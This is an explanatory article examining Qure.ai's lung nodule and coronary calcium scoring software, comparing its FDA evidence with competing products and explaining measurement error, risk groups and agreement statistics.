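Texture describes how completely a nodule hides the lung tissue behind it. deepc, an online marketplace for medical imaging software, lists three textures for Qure.ai's qCT: solid, part-solid and ground-glass. A solid nodule hides any blood vessels that run through it. A ground-glass nodule is a faint haze in which the vessels are still visible. It might measure −600 Hounsfield units, much closer to healthy lung than to a solid nodule. A part-solid nodule is a haze with a solid core.

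Many hazy spots come from infection or inflammation and disappear within months. Those that persist can be early cancers, though a purely ground-glass cancer usually grows slowly. Persistent part-solid nodules are more likely to be cancer than solid ones of the same size, and the size of their solid core matters more than that of the surrounding haze. Neither Pennic nor Hall mentions whether qCT Lung measures the core separately.

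A nodule's apparent texture can also depend on the scanner settings. A solid 4 mm nodule that straddles two 5 mm slices, as in the earlier example, can look like ground glass in both. A program using those slices could locate the nodule correctly but mislabel its texture.

Spiculation, the fine spikes at a nodule's edge, makes cancer more likely because tumours often grow into the surrounding tissue or pull on it, though scars can have spikes too. In the Brock model, a widely used formula for the chance that a nodule is cancer, spiculation slightly more than doubles the odds. It would raise a 2% chance of cancer to about 4%. That may be enough to bring the next scan forward, but the nodule is still far more likely to be harmless.

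Calcification is reassuring when it fills the nodule, sits in its centre, or forms rings or popcorn-like clumps. A few specks off to one side do not rule out cancer, because a tumour can grow around an old calcified scar. For calcification, the deepc listing gives only its presence as an output. If qCT Lung also reports just yes or no, a "calcified" result could be falsely reassuring, and the physician will have to look at the pattern.

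### Whether "diagnosis" includes a cancer score

Under 892.2060, the FDA defines diagnosis software broadly: it helps characterize lesions as suspicious for cancer and "provides information about the lesion(s) to the user", who makes the diagnosis. A program that reported only that a nodule was solid, spiculated and not calcified might well qualify, even if it couldn't determine whether the nodule was cancer.

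Some programs also give a relative score. RevealAI-Lung gives each nodule a number from 0 to 1, but the FDA document states that this is "not a percentage cancer risk", so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of cancer. That chance depends on how common cancer is in the patient group, just as a detector's positive predictive value depends on how common nodules are.

Optellum's software, which RevealDx used as its predicate, is an example of the problem. It gives a score from 1 to 10 beside a chart of how common cancer is at each score, in a population where 30% of nodules are cancerous. Suppose half of the nodules with a certain score in that population are cancerous. The odds of cancer are 1 to 1 at that score, compared with 0.43 to 1 overall, so the score multiplies the odds by about 2.3. In a clinic where only 5% of nodules are cancerous, the same score raises the odds from 0.053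 to about 0.12, a probability of 11%, so a physician who relied on the chart's 50% would greatly overestimate the risk.

qCT LN Quant, Qure.ai's earlier measurement software, also includes a calculator for the Brock model, which estimates the probability that a nodule is malignant. The company's 2024 announcement, *Qure.ai launches FDA cleared AI solution for advanced lung nodule quantification*, lists "Brock malignancy risk scores" among the program's outputs. But according to the FDA summary, the software fills in only the nodule's diameter, and the physician enters the rest. The risk estimate therefore comes from a published formula, not from the software's assessment of the nodule's appearance. The formula applies to nodules found on a first screening scan, so it may be inaccurate for nodules found by chance in other kinds of patients.

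Neither Pennic nor Hall mentions a cancer score for qCT Lung. A version with European (CE) certification does assign each nodule a "malignancy risk score", according to *AI for lung cancer screening programs*, an undated page on Qure.ai's website. If the FDA had cleared such a score, the company would almost certainly have included it in the announcement, so the US version probably describes nodules without rating their risk.

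Software that only describes nodules would give the same output for two patients with identical 8 mm solid, spiculated nodules. If one is a 68-year-old who has smoked for forty years and the other is a 30-year-old who has never smoked and recently had pneumonia, the first is much more likely to have cancer. The physician still has to consider each patient's age and history.

### How a nodule detector works

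Most nodule detectors go through roughly the same steps, although some combine two or more of them in one neural network.

The program first searches for candidate nodules. It treats the stack of slices as a single three-dimensional image and divides it into overlapping pieces. A neural network, trained on scans in which radiologists have marked the nodules, scores each location for how much it resembles one. The threshold at this stage is deliberately low because the later steps cannot recover a nodule that the search has missed. As a result, many of the candidates aren't nodules. They are often blood vessels, because a vessel that runs straight through a slice looks like a small round spot.

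A second network then removes false positives by examining a small cube of the scan around each candidate. The cube shows whether the candidate ends, as a nodule does, or continues into the neighbouring slices like a vessel. As an invented example, suppose the search finds 98% of nodules but also marks 40 wrong spots per scan. If the second network rejects 98% of the wrong spots and keeps 96% of the detected nodules, the program produces 0.8 wrong marks per scan with a sensitivity of 94%.

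Next comes segmentation, in which the program decides which blocks of the image belong to the nodule. It can then get the volume by counting them. If each block measures 0.7 by 0.7 by 1 mm, its volume is 0.49 mm³, and a round nodule 8 mm across contains about 547 of them. Many of these lie at the edge, where a block may be part nodule and part lung, so a small shift in the outline makes a surprisingly large difference:

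| True diameter | Diameter with the outline 0.5 mm too far out all round | Error in volume |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 5 mm | +95% |
| 8 mm | 9 mm | +42% |
| 20 mm | 21 mm | +16% |

Half a millimetre is less than the width of one block in this example, so small nodules are hard to measure even when they are easy to see.

In the last step, classification, the program assigns labels such as "solid" or "spiculated". To train it, the developer needs nodules that already have the right labels. For spiculation, a radiologist's opinion is enough. For a cancer score, the developer needs to know whether each nodule turned out to be cancer, which can take a biopsy or years of follow-up. RevealDx, for example, used only nodules with a definite diagnosis, and its training data included at least five years of follow-up. A cancer score therefore takes much more work to develop than a set of descriptors.

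Qure.ai has disclosed very little about how its software finds, describes and measures nodules. Pennic and Hall describe what qCT Lung reports but not how it works. The company says it trained the European version's algorithm on more than 200,000 chest CTs, but doesn't describe the networks or the labels. The FDA summary for qCT LN Quant is more informative, but in that program the user finds the nodule and places two points on it. The software then helps draw the outline, and the user can adjust it before accepting the measurements.

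The three programs have confusingly similar names, and Qure.ai's web page even uses "qCT-LN Quant" in a heading about the European product. They differ in important ways:

| | qCT LN Quant (US, 2024) | qCT Lung (US, 2026) | qCT-Lung (Europe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nodules | No, the user does | Yes | Yes |
| Nodule size | 6 mm and up, solid only | 4 to 30 mm | From 3 mm |
| Texture, spiculation, calcification | No | Yes | Yes |
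| Diameter and volume | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth between scans | Yes | Not announced | Yes |
| Cancer risk | Brock calculator | Not announced | Malignancy risk score |

Qure.ai claims that the European version has a sensitivity of 95%, with fewer than one false positive per scan. The company's page doesn't describe a test set, identify who set the reference standard, or specify whether the 95% refers to nodules or scans. It also doesn't break the figure down by size, so the sensitivity for 3 mm nodules could be much lower. The figure is plausible for a good detector on a favourable set of scans, but it is weak evidence about the US program, which may use a different model or threshold.

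### The test of qCT LN Quant

Pennic and Hall report no test results for qCT Lung, and the company's FDA records in *Qure.Ai Technologies* predate the clearance. The closest US evidence is in the FDA summary for qCT LN Quant, which reports a test of measurement but not of detection or description.

Qure.ai tested the program on 216 solid nodules in 118 chest CT scans from 104 people. Three expert radiologists independently traced the boundary of each nodule in every slice, and these outlines served as the reference standard. The company then calculated the error for each nodule as a percentage of the radiologists' value, ignoring whether the software was too high or too low, and reported the median:

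| Measurement | Median error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average diameter | 11.1% | 9.1% to 11.1% |
| Long axis | 11.1% | 9.5% to 12.5% |
| Short axis | 14.3% | 14.0% to 16.7% |
| Volume | 20.7% | 17.3% to 22.4% |

The long axis is the longest line that fits across the nodule in one slice, and the short axis is the longest line at right angles to it. For an 8 mm nodule, an error of 11.1% is about 0.9 mm. Since 11.1% is the median error, about half of the nodules had errors at least that large, and the summary does not show how large the worst errors were.

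The diameter errors of 11.1% and 14.3% match one ninth and one seventh, as one would expect if Qure.ai recorded diameters in whole millimetres and the software was typically off by one millimetre. If so, part of the error comes from rounding.

The software's volumes look more accurate than its diameters, even though their percentage error is larger. If the software had drawn every outline 11.1% too wide in all directions, the volumes would have been 37% too large. The median volume error was 20.7%, which corresponds to an error of only 6% or 7% in the diameter of a sphere. This makes sense even without rounding, because a diameter depends on two points at the edge of one slice, whereas small mistakes around the whole surface partly cancel out in a volume. Volume is therefore probably the better measure for a physician who wants to know how big a nodule is.

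NinesMeasure, one of the program's two predicates, had errors of 11.3% for the long axis and 13.1% for the short axis. The FDA could reasonably regard the two programs as equivalent, although they may not have been tested on the same nodules.

The results do not carry over well to qCT Lung. qCT LN Quant measures only solid nodules of at least 6 mm, on scans without contrast, and its labelling excludes patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring disease of the lungs) or extensive granulomatous disease, which can leave many small nodules. qCT Lung covers nodules as small as 4 mm, where the same shift in the outline causes more than twice the percentage error in volume as at 8 mm. If it also measures ground-glass nodules, it has to outline nodules without a sharp edge. And when the software finds the nodule itself, a user may not be placing points on it to guide the outline. Qure.ai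 may have improved its method since 2024, but the older test would not show any improvement.

### Measuring growth

Physicians often learn more from a nodule's growth than from its appearance. Scars tend to stay the same size for years, while most solid lung cancers double in volume within about 400 days. The usual measure is the volume doubling time, which is the time the nodule would take to double in volume if it kept growing at the same rate. For a round nodule of diameter *d*,

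$$V = \frac{\pi}{6}d^3$$

and if its volume goes from V₁ to V₂ in *t* days,

$$\text{doubling time} = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(V_2/V_1)}$$

If a nodule grows from 8 to 9 mm in diameter in 90 days, its volume rises from 268 to 382 mm³, an increase of 42%, and its doubling time is about 177 days. That growth rate is typical of cancer, even though the diameter has increased by only 1 mm.

If the nodule grows only from 8 to 8.4 mm, its volume rises by about 16%, to 310 mm³, and its doubling time is 426 days. That increase is smaller than the 20.7% median error of qCT LN Quant, so the software might not detect it.

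Whether it can depends on how the errors on the two scans are related. If the software draws the outline of this nodule too large and overestimates its volume by 20.7% both times, it will measure 324 and then 375 mm³. Both numbers are wrong, but their ratio is still 1.16, so the doubling time is correct. This kind of error is likely when the cause is the same on both scans, such as a vessel next to the nodule that the software always includes.

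Errors that differ between the scans do not cancel. If the software's measurement is 10% too high on the first scan and 10% too low on the second, the nodule will appear to have shrunk by 5%. If a nodule hasn't changed, but the software measures it 10% too low and then 10% too high, it will appear to have grown by 22% in 90 days, with a doubling time of 311 days. A patient with a harmless scar could be sent for a biopsy as a result.

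The slice thickness, the radiation dose, the scanner and how deeply the patient breathes in can all change between scans. The FDA summary for qCT LN Quant therefore warns users to repeat the original scan settings at follow-up, and says that accuracy "cannot be assured" otherwise. A hospital can't control the settings used for a first scan at another hospital.

A change of software could cause the same trouble. If a hospital measured a nodule with qCT LN Quant last year and uses qCT Lung this year, the two programs may draw the edge differently. If the new program drew it half a millimetre further out all round, an unchanged 8 mm nodule would seem to have grown by 42% in volume. The same could happen after an update to a single program. The hospital can avoid this by running the new software on both scans, provided it still has the old images.

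Qure.ai's published test doesn't show how reliable the growth figures are, because it compared the software with radiologists, not one scan with another. A better test is to scan volunteers twice within a few minutes, letting them get off the table in between. No nodule grows in that time, so any difference is measurement error. The physician can also wait longer between scans. A nodule with a doubling time of 426 days would be 81% bigger after a year, which is much harder to mistake for measurement error, but a patient with cancer would lose time.

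### Other nodule programs cleared in 2026

qCT Lung combines functions that Synapse Lung Nodule AI and RevealAI-Lung perform separately. The makers of those two products ran reader studies that measured different skills, although the results look similar.

| | Synapse Lung Nodule AI | RevealAI-Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Detection and measurement | Diagnosis |
| Nodules | 4 mm and up, in lung cancer screening | 6 to 15 mm, found by chance |
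| Readers | 15 chest radiologists | 10 radiologists |
| Cases | 300 | 108 |
| What the area under the curve measures | Telling scans with nodules from scans without | Telling cancers from harmless nodules |
| Area without the software | 0.768 | 0.538 |
| Area with the software | 0.835 | 0.719 |

The larger gain for RevealAI-Lung does not mean that it is the better product. RevealDx chose pairs of cancers and harmless nodules of nearly equal size, averaging 9.2 and 9.1 mm, so the radiologists could not rely on size, their most useful clue. Without the software they did little better than chance, and three of the ten did worse than chance. All ten improved with the score, by between 0.11 and 0.26, so the software does seem to help. It would add less in a hospital, where the cancers would tend to be bigger and the radiologists could also use the patient's history. Optellum's software raised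 the area from 0.819 to 0.888 in its own reader study, and the readers' much better starting point suggests that their cases were easier.

The company also analyzed the RevealAI-Lung results by counting a nodule as suspicious if a reader gave it at least a 5% chance of being cancer. By this measure, the software raised the readers' sensitivity from 68% to 82% and their specificity from 34% to 47%. Even with the software, the readers flagged more than half of the harmless nodules. The study used a deliberately difficult set of cases, according to the FDA summary, and the percentages would be different for ordinary patients.

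RevealDx also tested the program by itself on 675 patients from the US, Canada and the UK, 276 of whom had cancer. The area under the curve was above 0.8 in each of the three groups. The training data came from a US screening trial, but the FDA cleared the program only for nodules found by chance, not through screening. A nodule clinic that sees both kinds of patient would have to distinguish between them before using the program.

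Fujifilm's study is closer to the detection half of qCT Lung. A third of its scans contained nodules. With the software, the readers also located nodules more accurately, raising their localization score from 0.723 to 0.800. They read each scan about 46 seconds faster, even though checking the software's marks takes time. All the readers specialized in chest imaging, so the study does not show how much a general radiologist would gain.

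Fujifilm's Innolitics record also gives a Dice coefficient of 0.81, which measures how well the software's outlines match the reference outlines. It is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. Outlining an 8 mm nodule as 9 mm, with the same centre, would score about 0.83. A score of 0.81 is respectable, but errors large enough to affect a growth measurement are still possible.

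Median Technologies' eyonis LCS, which the FDA also cleared in 2026, is more like qCT Lung than either of these because it both finds and assesses nodules. However, it is for lung cancer screening, and Pennic and Hall mention no such restriction for qCT Lung.

On its own, Fujifilm's software found 78.3% of nodules, with 0.76 false positives per scan. Qure.ai claims 95% for its European version, but the two detectors could be equally good, because the tests may have used different mixes of nodules. For example, a program that finds 98% of nodules over 6 mm but only 70% of smaller ones would find 95% of the nodules in a test set where one in nine was small, and 78% in a set where seven in ten were.

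## Scoring coronary calcium with qCT CAC

qCT CAC turns the calcium in a patient's coronary arteries into one number. Pennic and Hall both call it an overall calcium score without naming the scale, but it is almost certainly the Agatston score, which most competing programs report. Arthur Agatston and colleagues published the method in 1990. Describing a nodule takes judgment, whereas the Agatston score is simple arithmetic, and two readers who mark the same spots as coronary calcium will get the same total. The harder problem is that two scans of the same patient can give quite different totals.

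### How the score works

The reader, who may be a technologist or a program, goes through the scan slice by slice and marks every spot in a coronary artery that measures at least 130 Hounsfield units. The reader then multiplies the area of each spot, in square millimetres, by a weight that depends on its brightest point:

| Peak density (Hounsfield units) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 130 to 199 | 1 |
| 200 to 299 | 2 |
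| 300 to 399 | 3 |
| 400 or more | 4 |

If spot *i* has area *A* and weight *w*, the score is the sum over all slices and all arteries:

$$\text{Agatston score} = \sum_i A_i \times w_i$$

Suppose a patient has two deposits, each visible in a single slice. The first covers 5 mm² and peaks at 250 units, so it scores 5 × 2 = 10. The second covers 4 mm² and peaks at 410, so it scores 4 × 4 = 16. The patient's total is 26. If the first deposit continued into the next slice with the same area and peak, it would add another 10, bringing the total to 36. Patients with heavy calcification can score several thousand.

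Because the weights go up in steps, a tiny difference in peak density can change the score. A 5 mm² deposit scores 10 if it peaks at 299 units and 15 if it peaks at 300, although one unit is far smaller than the random noise in any CT image. In a patient with dozens of deposits, some scores rise and others fall, so the total changes little. In a patient with only one or two deposits, the changes may not cancel out.

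qCT CAC also gives a breakdown by artery, which is probably less reliable than the total. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Non-ECG-Gated Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring*, a scoping review, compares automated with manual scores on the same routine scans, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. For the total, agreement was about 0.99. For the left main artery, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. The left main is only about a centimetre long and runs straight into the next artery, the left anterior descending, with no visible border on a scan without contrast. A spot near the junction could go to either one. The total stays the same whichever the program chooses, but a physician may worry more about calcium in the left main, because that artery supplies a large part of the heart.

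### The four risk groups

Physicians often look at the patient's risk group before the exact score. The usual groups are 0, 1 to 99, 100 to 399, and 400 or more. The FDA (2024) summary for Riverain Technologies' ClearRead CT CAC lists these groups for both ClearRead and its predicate, Bunkerhill's iCAC.

Neither Pennic nor Hall gives the cut-offs for qCT CAC. Since it has four groups, it probably follows the usual scheme, but some programs don't. According to Innolitics, TeraRecon's 2025 calcium software uses 0 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 400, and over 400. The usual scheme would put a patient with a score of 8 in the group with a little calcium, but TeraRecon's puts that patient in the lowest group, along with patients who have none.

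Physicians use the cut-offs to decide on treatment. The American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) notes that national guidelines recommend considering a calcium measurement for people at borderline to intermediate ten-year risk. In general, a score of 100 or more favors starting a cholesterol-lowering statin, while a score of 0 favors waiting unless the patient smokes or has diabetes.

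### From a gated scan to a routine one

Physicians developed the Agatston score for scans timed to the heartbeat, with 3 mm slices and no contrast. qCT CAC also applies to routine chest scans, which can differ in timing, slice thickness, use of contrast and radiation dose.

Motion can push the score either way. As a simplified example, suppose that blurring spreads a deposit over twice its area and halves the difference between its density and that of the surrounding tissue, which measures 40 units:

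| Deposit with the heart still | Score | The same deposit blurred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm² at 800 units | 16 | 8 mm² at 420 units | 32 |
| 4 mm² at 410 units | 16 | 8 mm² at 225 units | 16 |
| 4 mm² at 200 units | 8 | 8 mm² at 120 units | 0 |

The very dense deposit's score doubles because it keeps the top weight over a larger area. The faint deposit falls below 130 Hounsfield units and isn't counted. A patient whose only calcium is faint could therefore score zero on a routine scan.

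Thick slices hide small calcium deposits, much as they hide small nodules. A deposit 1.5 mm tall with a density of 300 units averages out at 170 in a 3 mm slice, which is enough to count, and at 118 in a 5 mm slice, which isn't. Thin slices can inflate the score, because a deposit 3 mm tall shows up in three 1 mm slices, and a program that simply added them up would triple the deposit's score. ClearRead scales its scores to 3 mm slices and does not accept thicker ones. Riverain explains in the FDA summary that it is unclear how much accuracy suffers beyond 3 mm. Other companies accept thicker slices, up to 5 mm in the case of iCAC. Neither Pennic nor Hall gives a limit for qCT CAC.

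A low radiation dose, as in lung cancer screening, makes the image noisier. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 units, tissue at 40 units will practically never reach 130 by chance. If the standard deviation is 30, about one pixel in 740 will. Readers usually ignore spots smaller than about 1 mm², which removes most of these pixels, but noise can also raise the score of a real deposit, because the deposit is weighted by its brightest pixel. Scanners often smooth low-dose images to reduce the noise, which can lower the brightness of a small deposit so much that it isn't counted.

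The standard rule fails on scans with contrast, because the whole artery can exceed 130 units and count as calcium. Bunkerhill's program for these scans avoids the problem by reporting the volume of calcium in cubic millimetres, according to Innolitics' *Bunkerhill Contrast CAC*. In its test, the program detected calcium with a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 92.9%, and its volumes mostly fell between 249 mm³ below and 198 mm³ above the reference. The record gives the average error as 25.41 mm³, but it must be minus 25.41 to lie midway between those limits. A physician cannot use such a volume directly to place a patient in the usual risk groups. Pennic and Hall don't mention whether qCT CAC accepts scans with contrast. If it doesn't, many routine chest scans will get no score.

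### Deciding which bright spots count

The difficult part of scoring coronary calcium is separating it from everything else in the chest that measures more than 130 Hounsfield units, including ribs, pacemaker wires, stents and calcium in the heart valves or the aorta. Once a program has marked the coronary calcium, calculating the score is simple arithmetic.

Hagopian, Strebel and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunistic Coronary Calcium Screening*, explain how they built such a program for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They trained a neural network on 446 routine scans in which a cardiologist had outlined the coronary calcium by hand. They first used only slices that contained calcium, then added calcium-free slices that the network had wrongly marked. The finished program groups neighbouring marked pixels into deposits and applies the Agatston formula.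 In one published example, it wrongly counted calcium in the aorta as coronary. The two are easy to confuse because the coronary arteries branch off the aorta, and a deposit in the aortic wall can lie within millimetres of one in the left main coronary artery.

HealthCCSng, a program from Nano-X AI, gives no risk group if it detects metal that suggests known heart disease, according to Innolitics' *HealthCCSng*, while the VA program scores such patients anyway. Withholding the result seems more sensible for patients with a stent, since their physicians already know they have coronary disease and the metal could inflate the score. Qure.ai's approach to metal is unknown.

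### Tests of comparable programs

The FDA summary for qCT CAC doesn't appear to be public yet, and neither Pennic nor Hall reports test results. The best available evidence therefore comes from similar programs that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2024.

HealthCCSng, originally from Zebra Medical Vision, was first on the market, and Innolitics also has a record of the Zebra version's test. Two competitors, iCAC (FDA, 2023) and a program from Imbio (Innolitics, *CAC Software*), used HealthCCSng as their predicate.

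| Program and date of clearance | Test set | Compared with | Agreement on risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCCSng, first version (September 2021) | 447 routine scans | Radiologists | 92.5%, three groups |
| iCAC (April 2023) | 762 pairs of scans | Gated scan of the same patient | 79.7%, four groups |
| Imbio CAC (June 2023) | 500 scans, half of them gated | Technologists using semi-automated software | Kappa 0.907, five groups |
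| HealthCCSng, second version (August 2024) | 427 routine scans | Radiologists | 89.5%, four groups |
| ClearRead CT CAC (December 2024) | 491 routine scans | Three radiologists in consensus | Kappa 0.959, four groups |

iCAC has the lowest percentage, but it also had the hardest test. The companies behind HealthCCSng and ClearRead compared their programs with radiologists who looked at routine scans. If motion had erased a deposit from the image, neither the radiologists nor the software could see it, and they would agree on a score that was too low. Bunkerhill used a gated scan of the same patient as its reference, so iCAC's result includes the errors that come from the routine scan itself. That is closer to what a physician needs to know, because the treatment guidelines rest on studies of gated scans.

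Bunkerhill aimed for 73% agreement and a positive predictive value of at least 65% for each group. The actual predictive values ranged from 68.1% to 90.1%. In the weakest group, almost a third of the patients iCAC placed there belonged in a different group according to their gated scans. The FDA still cleared iCAC, so qCT CAC's clearance doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate on routine scans.

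None of these summaries reports a reader study. The FDA cleared all five under 21 CFR 892.1750, the regulation for CT scanners. It doesn't require a product to improve readers' performance, which nodule detectors must do. qCT CAC probably comes under the same regulation. If so, its clearance is probably based on a standalone test.

A Mass General Brigham study that supports ClearRead may well be the same test as Riverain's for the FDA. Applied Radiology's *AI Tool Demonstrates High Accuracy for Coronary Calcium Scoring* (2025) describes the study as a test on 491 routine scans from five hospitals, and Riverain's test also used 491 scans from five sites. If they are the same test, the evidence should count only once.

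### Why group agreement can hide large errors

ClearRead's kappa of 0.959 is close to perfect, but its individual scores were often far from the radiologists'. The average difference was −12 points, and the 95% limits of agreement were −450 and +426, meaning that about 95% of the differences lay between those values.

Both results can be true because the groups are so uneven. The top group has no upper limit, so a patient whose score should be 2,000 stays in it even if the program is 400 points out. Riverain also chose patients to cover the entire range of scores, and errors tend to be larger in patients with more calcium. The limits of agreement therefore exaggerate the likely error for someone with a score of 50. These invented patients show how the size of an error and its effect on the group can come apart:

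| Reference score | Program's score | Error | Does the group change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | −400 | No |
| 150 | 350 | +200 | No |
| 95 | 105 | +10 | Yes, from 1–99 to 100–399 |
| 6 | 0 | −6 | Yes, from 1–99 to 0 |

Even a small error can affect treatment if it moves a patient's score across the boundary between groups. Suppose that a program's errors at scores around 100 have a standard deviation of 20 points. A patient whose true score is 110 then has a 31% chance of getting a result below 100, while a patient at 180 has almost no chance of this. A physician who sees only the group cannot tell these two patients apart. It is better to look at the score as well, and to treat a result of 95 or 105 as borderline.

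Kappa can make agreement look better than it is. It compares the observed share of matching labels, *p*ₒ, with the share that would match by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version, which Riverain used, an error of three groups counts nine times as much as an error of one. This seems reasonable, but it lets a program put many patients in the neighbouring group and still get a high kappa.

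The HealthCCSng record makes it possible to check how much difference this makes. Nano-X AI ran the program on both a gated and a routine scan of 100 patients:

| Group on the gated scan | Routine scan: 0 | 1–99 | 100–399 | 400+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 1–99 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| 100–399 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 22 |
| 400+ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 33 |

Only 68 of the 100 patients were in the same group on both scans. The unweighted kappa for this table is 0.57, and the quadratically weighted kappa is 0.87. In its internal tests, Riverain regarded a weighted kappa above 0.85 as excellent. HealthCCSng would meet that standard, even though 32 patients were in different groups on the two scans.

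Most of the errors were also too low, with the routine scan placing 26 patients in a lower group than the gated scan did and 6 in a higher one. The same program scored both scans, so different readers cannot explain this, but blurred or diluted deposits could. The company warns in the summary that scoring on routine scans "is not as accurate as on gated CT scans".

Correlation is an even weaker guide. If a program gave every patient half the correct score, the correlation would be 1, but a patient who should score 180 would get 90 and be placed in the wrong group. HealthCCSng's scores on the two kinds of scan had a correlation of 0.85.

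### The Veterans Affairs study and false zeros

Hagopian and colleagues provide the most detailed public test of automated scoring on routine scans. They drew on 98 VA medical centres and tested the program on 795 patients who had a routine scan and a gated scan within a year of each other, 4.3 months apart on average. The scans came from several manufacturers, and the team kept patients with pacemakers, stents and artificial valves. NEJM AI published the study in 2025, after the preprint. The preprint gives these results, with radiologists' scores from the gated scans as the reference:

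| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any calcium | 91.9% | 79.5% | 94.8% | 70.5% |
| 100 or more | 86.7% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| 400 or more | 80.2% | 92.1% | 86.9% | 87.7% |

In 89.4% of cases, the program correctly determined whether the patient had any calcium. That is only about 9 percentage points higher than it would have scored by reporting calcium for every patient, because 80% of them had it. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *New Study Shows Promise of Veterans Affairs AI Model* (2025) wrongly describes the 89.4% as accuracy at detecting "high plaque levels", but in the preprint it is the accuracy at distinguishing zero calcium from any calcium.

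A score of zero was the least trustworthy result. The percentages imply that the program gave a zero to about 176 patients, about 52 of whom had calcium on their gated scan. In the HealthCCSng table, 12 of the 28 zeros on routine scans were false.

The share of zero scores that are false depends on how common calcium is. Among 1,000 younger patients, 400 of whom have calcium, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 477 true zeros and 32 false ones, so only 6% of the zeros would be false. The real share would probably be higher, because younger patients tend to have smaller deposits, which are easier to miss.

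If a 55-year-old at intermediate risk would have a gated score of 6, qCT CAC might well return a zero on a routine scan, and the physician might then put off a statin that a visible deposit would have supported. The patient would have very little calcium, though. All 12 of HealthCCSng's false zeros had gated scores below 100. A zero on a routine scan is therefore decent evidence that a patient doesn't have a lot of calcium, but poor evidence that they have none. If the decision depends on a true zero, a gated scan would be worth considering.

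High scores on routine scans are more dependable. When the VA program reported a score of 400 or more, the result matched the gated scan 87% of the time. Four cardiologists reviewed 531 lung screening scans that the program had scored above 400 and judged that 527 of the patients had enough calcium to justify cholesterol-lowering treatment. They looked only at slices the program had marked, so they could identify false alarms but not missed calcium.

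On Siemens scanners, the program found only 14 of the 29 patients with scores of 400 or more (48%), compared with 84% on Toshiba scanners. The Siemens group is small, and the researchers looked at many subgroups, but the gap is too large to dismiss as chance. A hospital that buys qCT CAC should ask for results from its own make of scanner.

Only 46 of the 795 patients were women. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers took part in the study, also lists the all-veteran population as a limitation. But lung screening studies elsewhere have found similar error rates. In *Fully automated coronary artery calcium score and risk categorization from chest CT*, published in January 2025, a program trained on only 80 patients put 78.8% of 1,442 people in the same one of five groups as manual scoring did. It did best with scores above 1,000 and worst with scores from 1 to 99.

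### Automated scores and later heart attacks and deaths

An inaccurate score can still be useful if it identifies the patients who later become ill. Hagopian and colleagues followed the patients with paired scans for up to ten years:

| Outcome within ten years | Score of 0 | Score above 400 | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, by automated score on the routine scan | 25.4% | 60.2% | 3.49 |
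| Death, by radiologist's score on the gated scan | 22.8% | 53.4% | 3.17 |
| First heart attack, stroke or death, by automated score | 33.5% | 63.8% | 3.00 |

A hazard ratio of 3.49 means that, at any given time, patients in the high group were dying at about three and a half times the rate of those with a score of zero. The automated scores separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as the gated scores did. This makes sense despite the measurement errors, because the comparison is between the two extreme groups, and the errors rarely move a patient from one to the other (none did in the HealthCCSng table).

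The team also ran the program on 2023 lung screening scans from 8,052 veterans, of whom 38.4% scored above 400. Within 11 months, 2.7% of that group had died, compared with 0.8% of those who scored zero. The pattern was similar at 48 centres that had contributed no training scans, so what the program learned probably applies beyond the hospitals it was trained on.

These comparisons do not adjust for age, smoking or other illnesses. A 75-year-old is more likely than a 55-year-old to have a high calcium score and also more likely to die of something unrelated to the heart. The VA figures therefore show that people with high scores are at high risk, but not how much the score adds to what a physician already knows from the patient's age and history.

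An older study did adjust for other risk factors. According to *Lung Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2025 review, Chiles and colleagues scored lung screening scans of 1,442 patients and compared their rates of death from coronary heart disease with those of patients who had no calcium:

| Agatston score | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.27 | 0.69 to 2.53 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3.57 | 2.14 to 7.48 |
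| Over 1,000 | 6.63 | 3.57 to 14.97 |

The interval for scores of 1 to 100 includes 1, so the study could not establish that these patients were at higher risk than those with a score of zero. This makes false zeros somewhat less worrying. But the routine scans may have missed calcium in some patients who scored zero, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

Chiles and colleagues also had the calcium graded by eye as mild, moderate or severe. The hazard ratios were 2.09, 3.86 and 6.95, so a quick visual grade predicted deaths about as well as a calculated score. qCT CAC may add little beyond a number for radiologists who already look for coronary calcium and report it. It is more useful where radiologists overlook calcium or leave it out of their reports.

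A larger evaluation tested a program on 20,084 people from four studies, after its developers had trained it on 1,636 heart scans. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a 2026 review, reports that the risk of cardiovascular events rose with each calcium group in both heavy smokers and patients with chest pain. These studies are good evidence that automated scores predict heart disease and death, but trials are needed to show whether acting on the scores helps patients.

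### Competing calcium software

qCT CAC has many competitors. Innolitics counts seven calcium-scoring devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 alone. The FDA cleared HealthCCSng for routine scans five years before it cleared qCT CAC. iCAC, ClearRead and the second version of HealthCCSng all report an exact score and place it in one of four groups, as qCT CAC does.

Software that covers both gated and routine scans is less common, but Imbio's has been cleared for both since 2023. Bunkerhill has a separate program for gated scans, which Innolitics' *CAC (gated) Algorithm* dates to September 2024. Imbio and ClearRead also provide a breakdown by artery.

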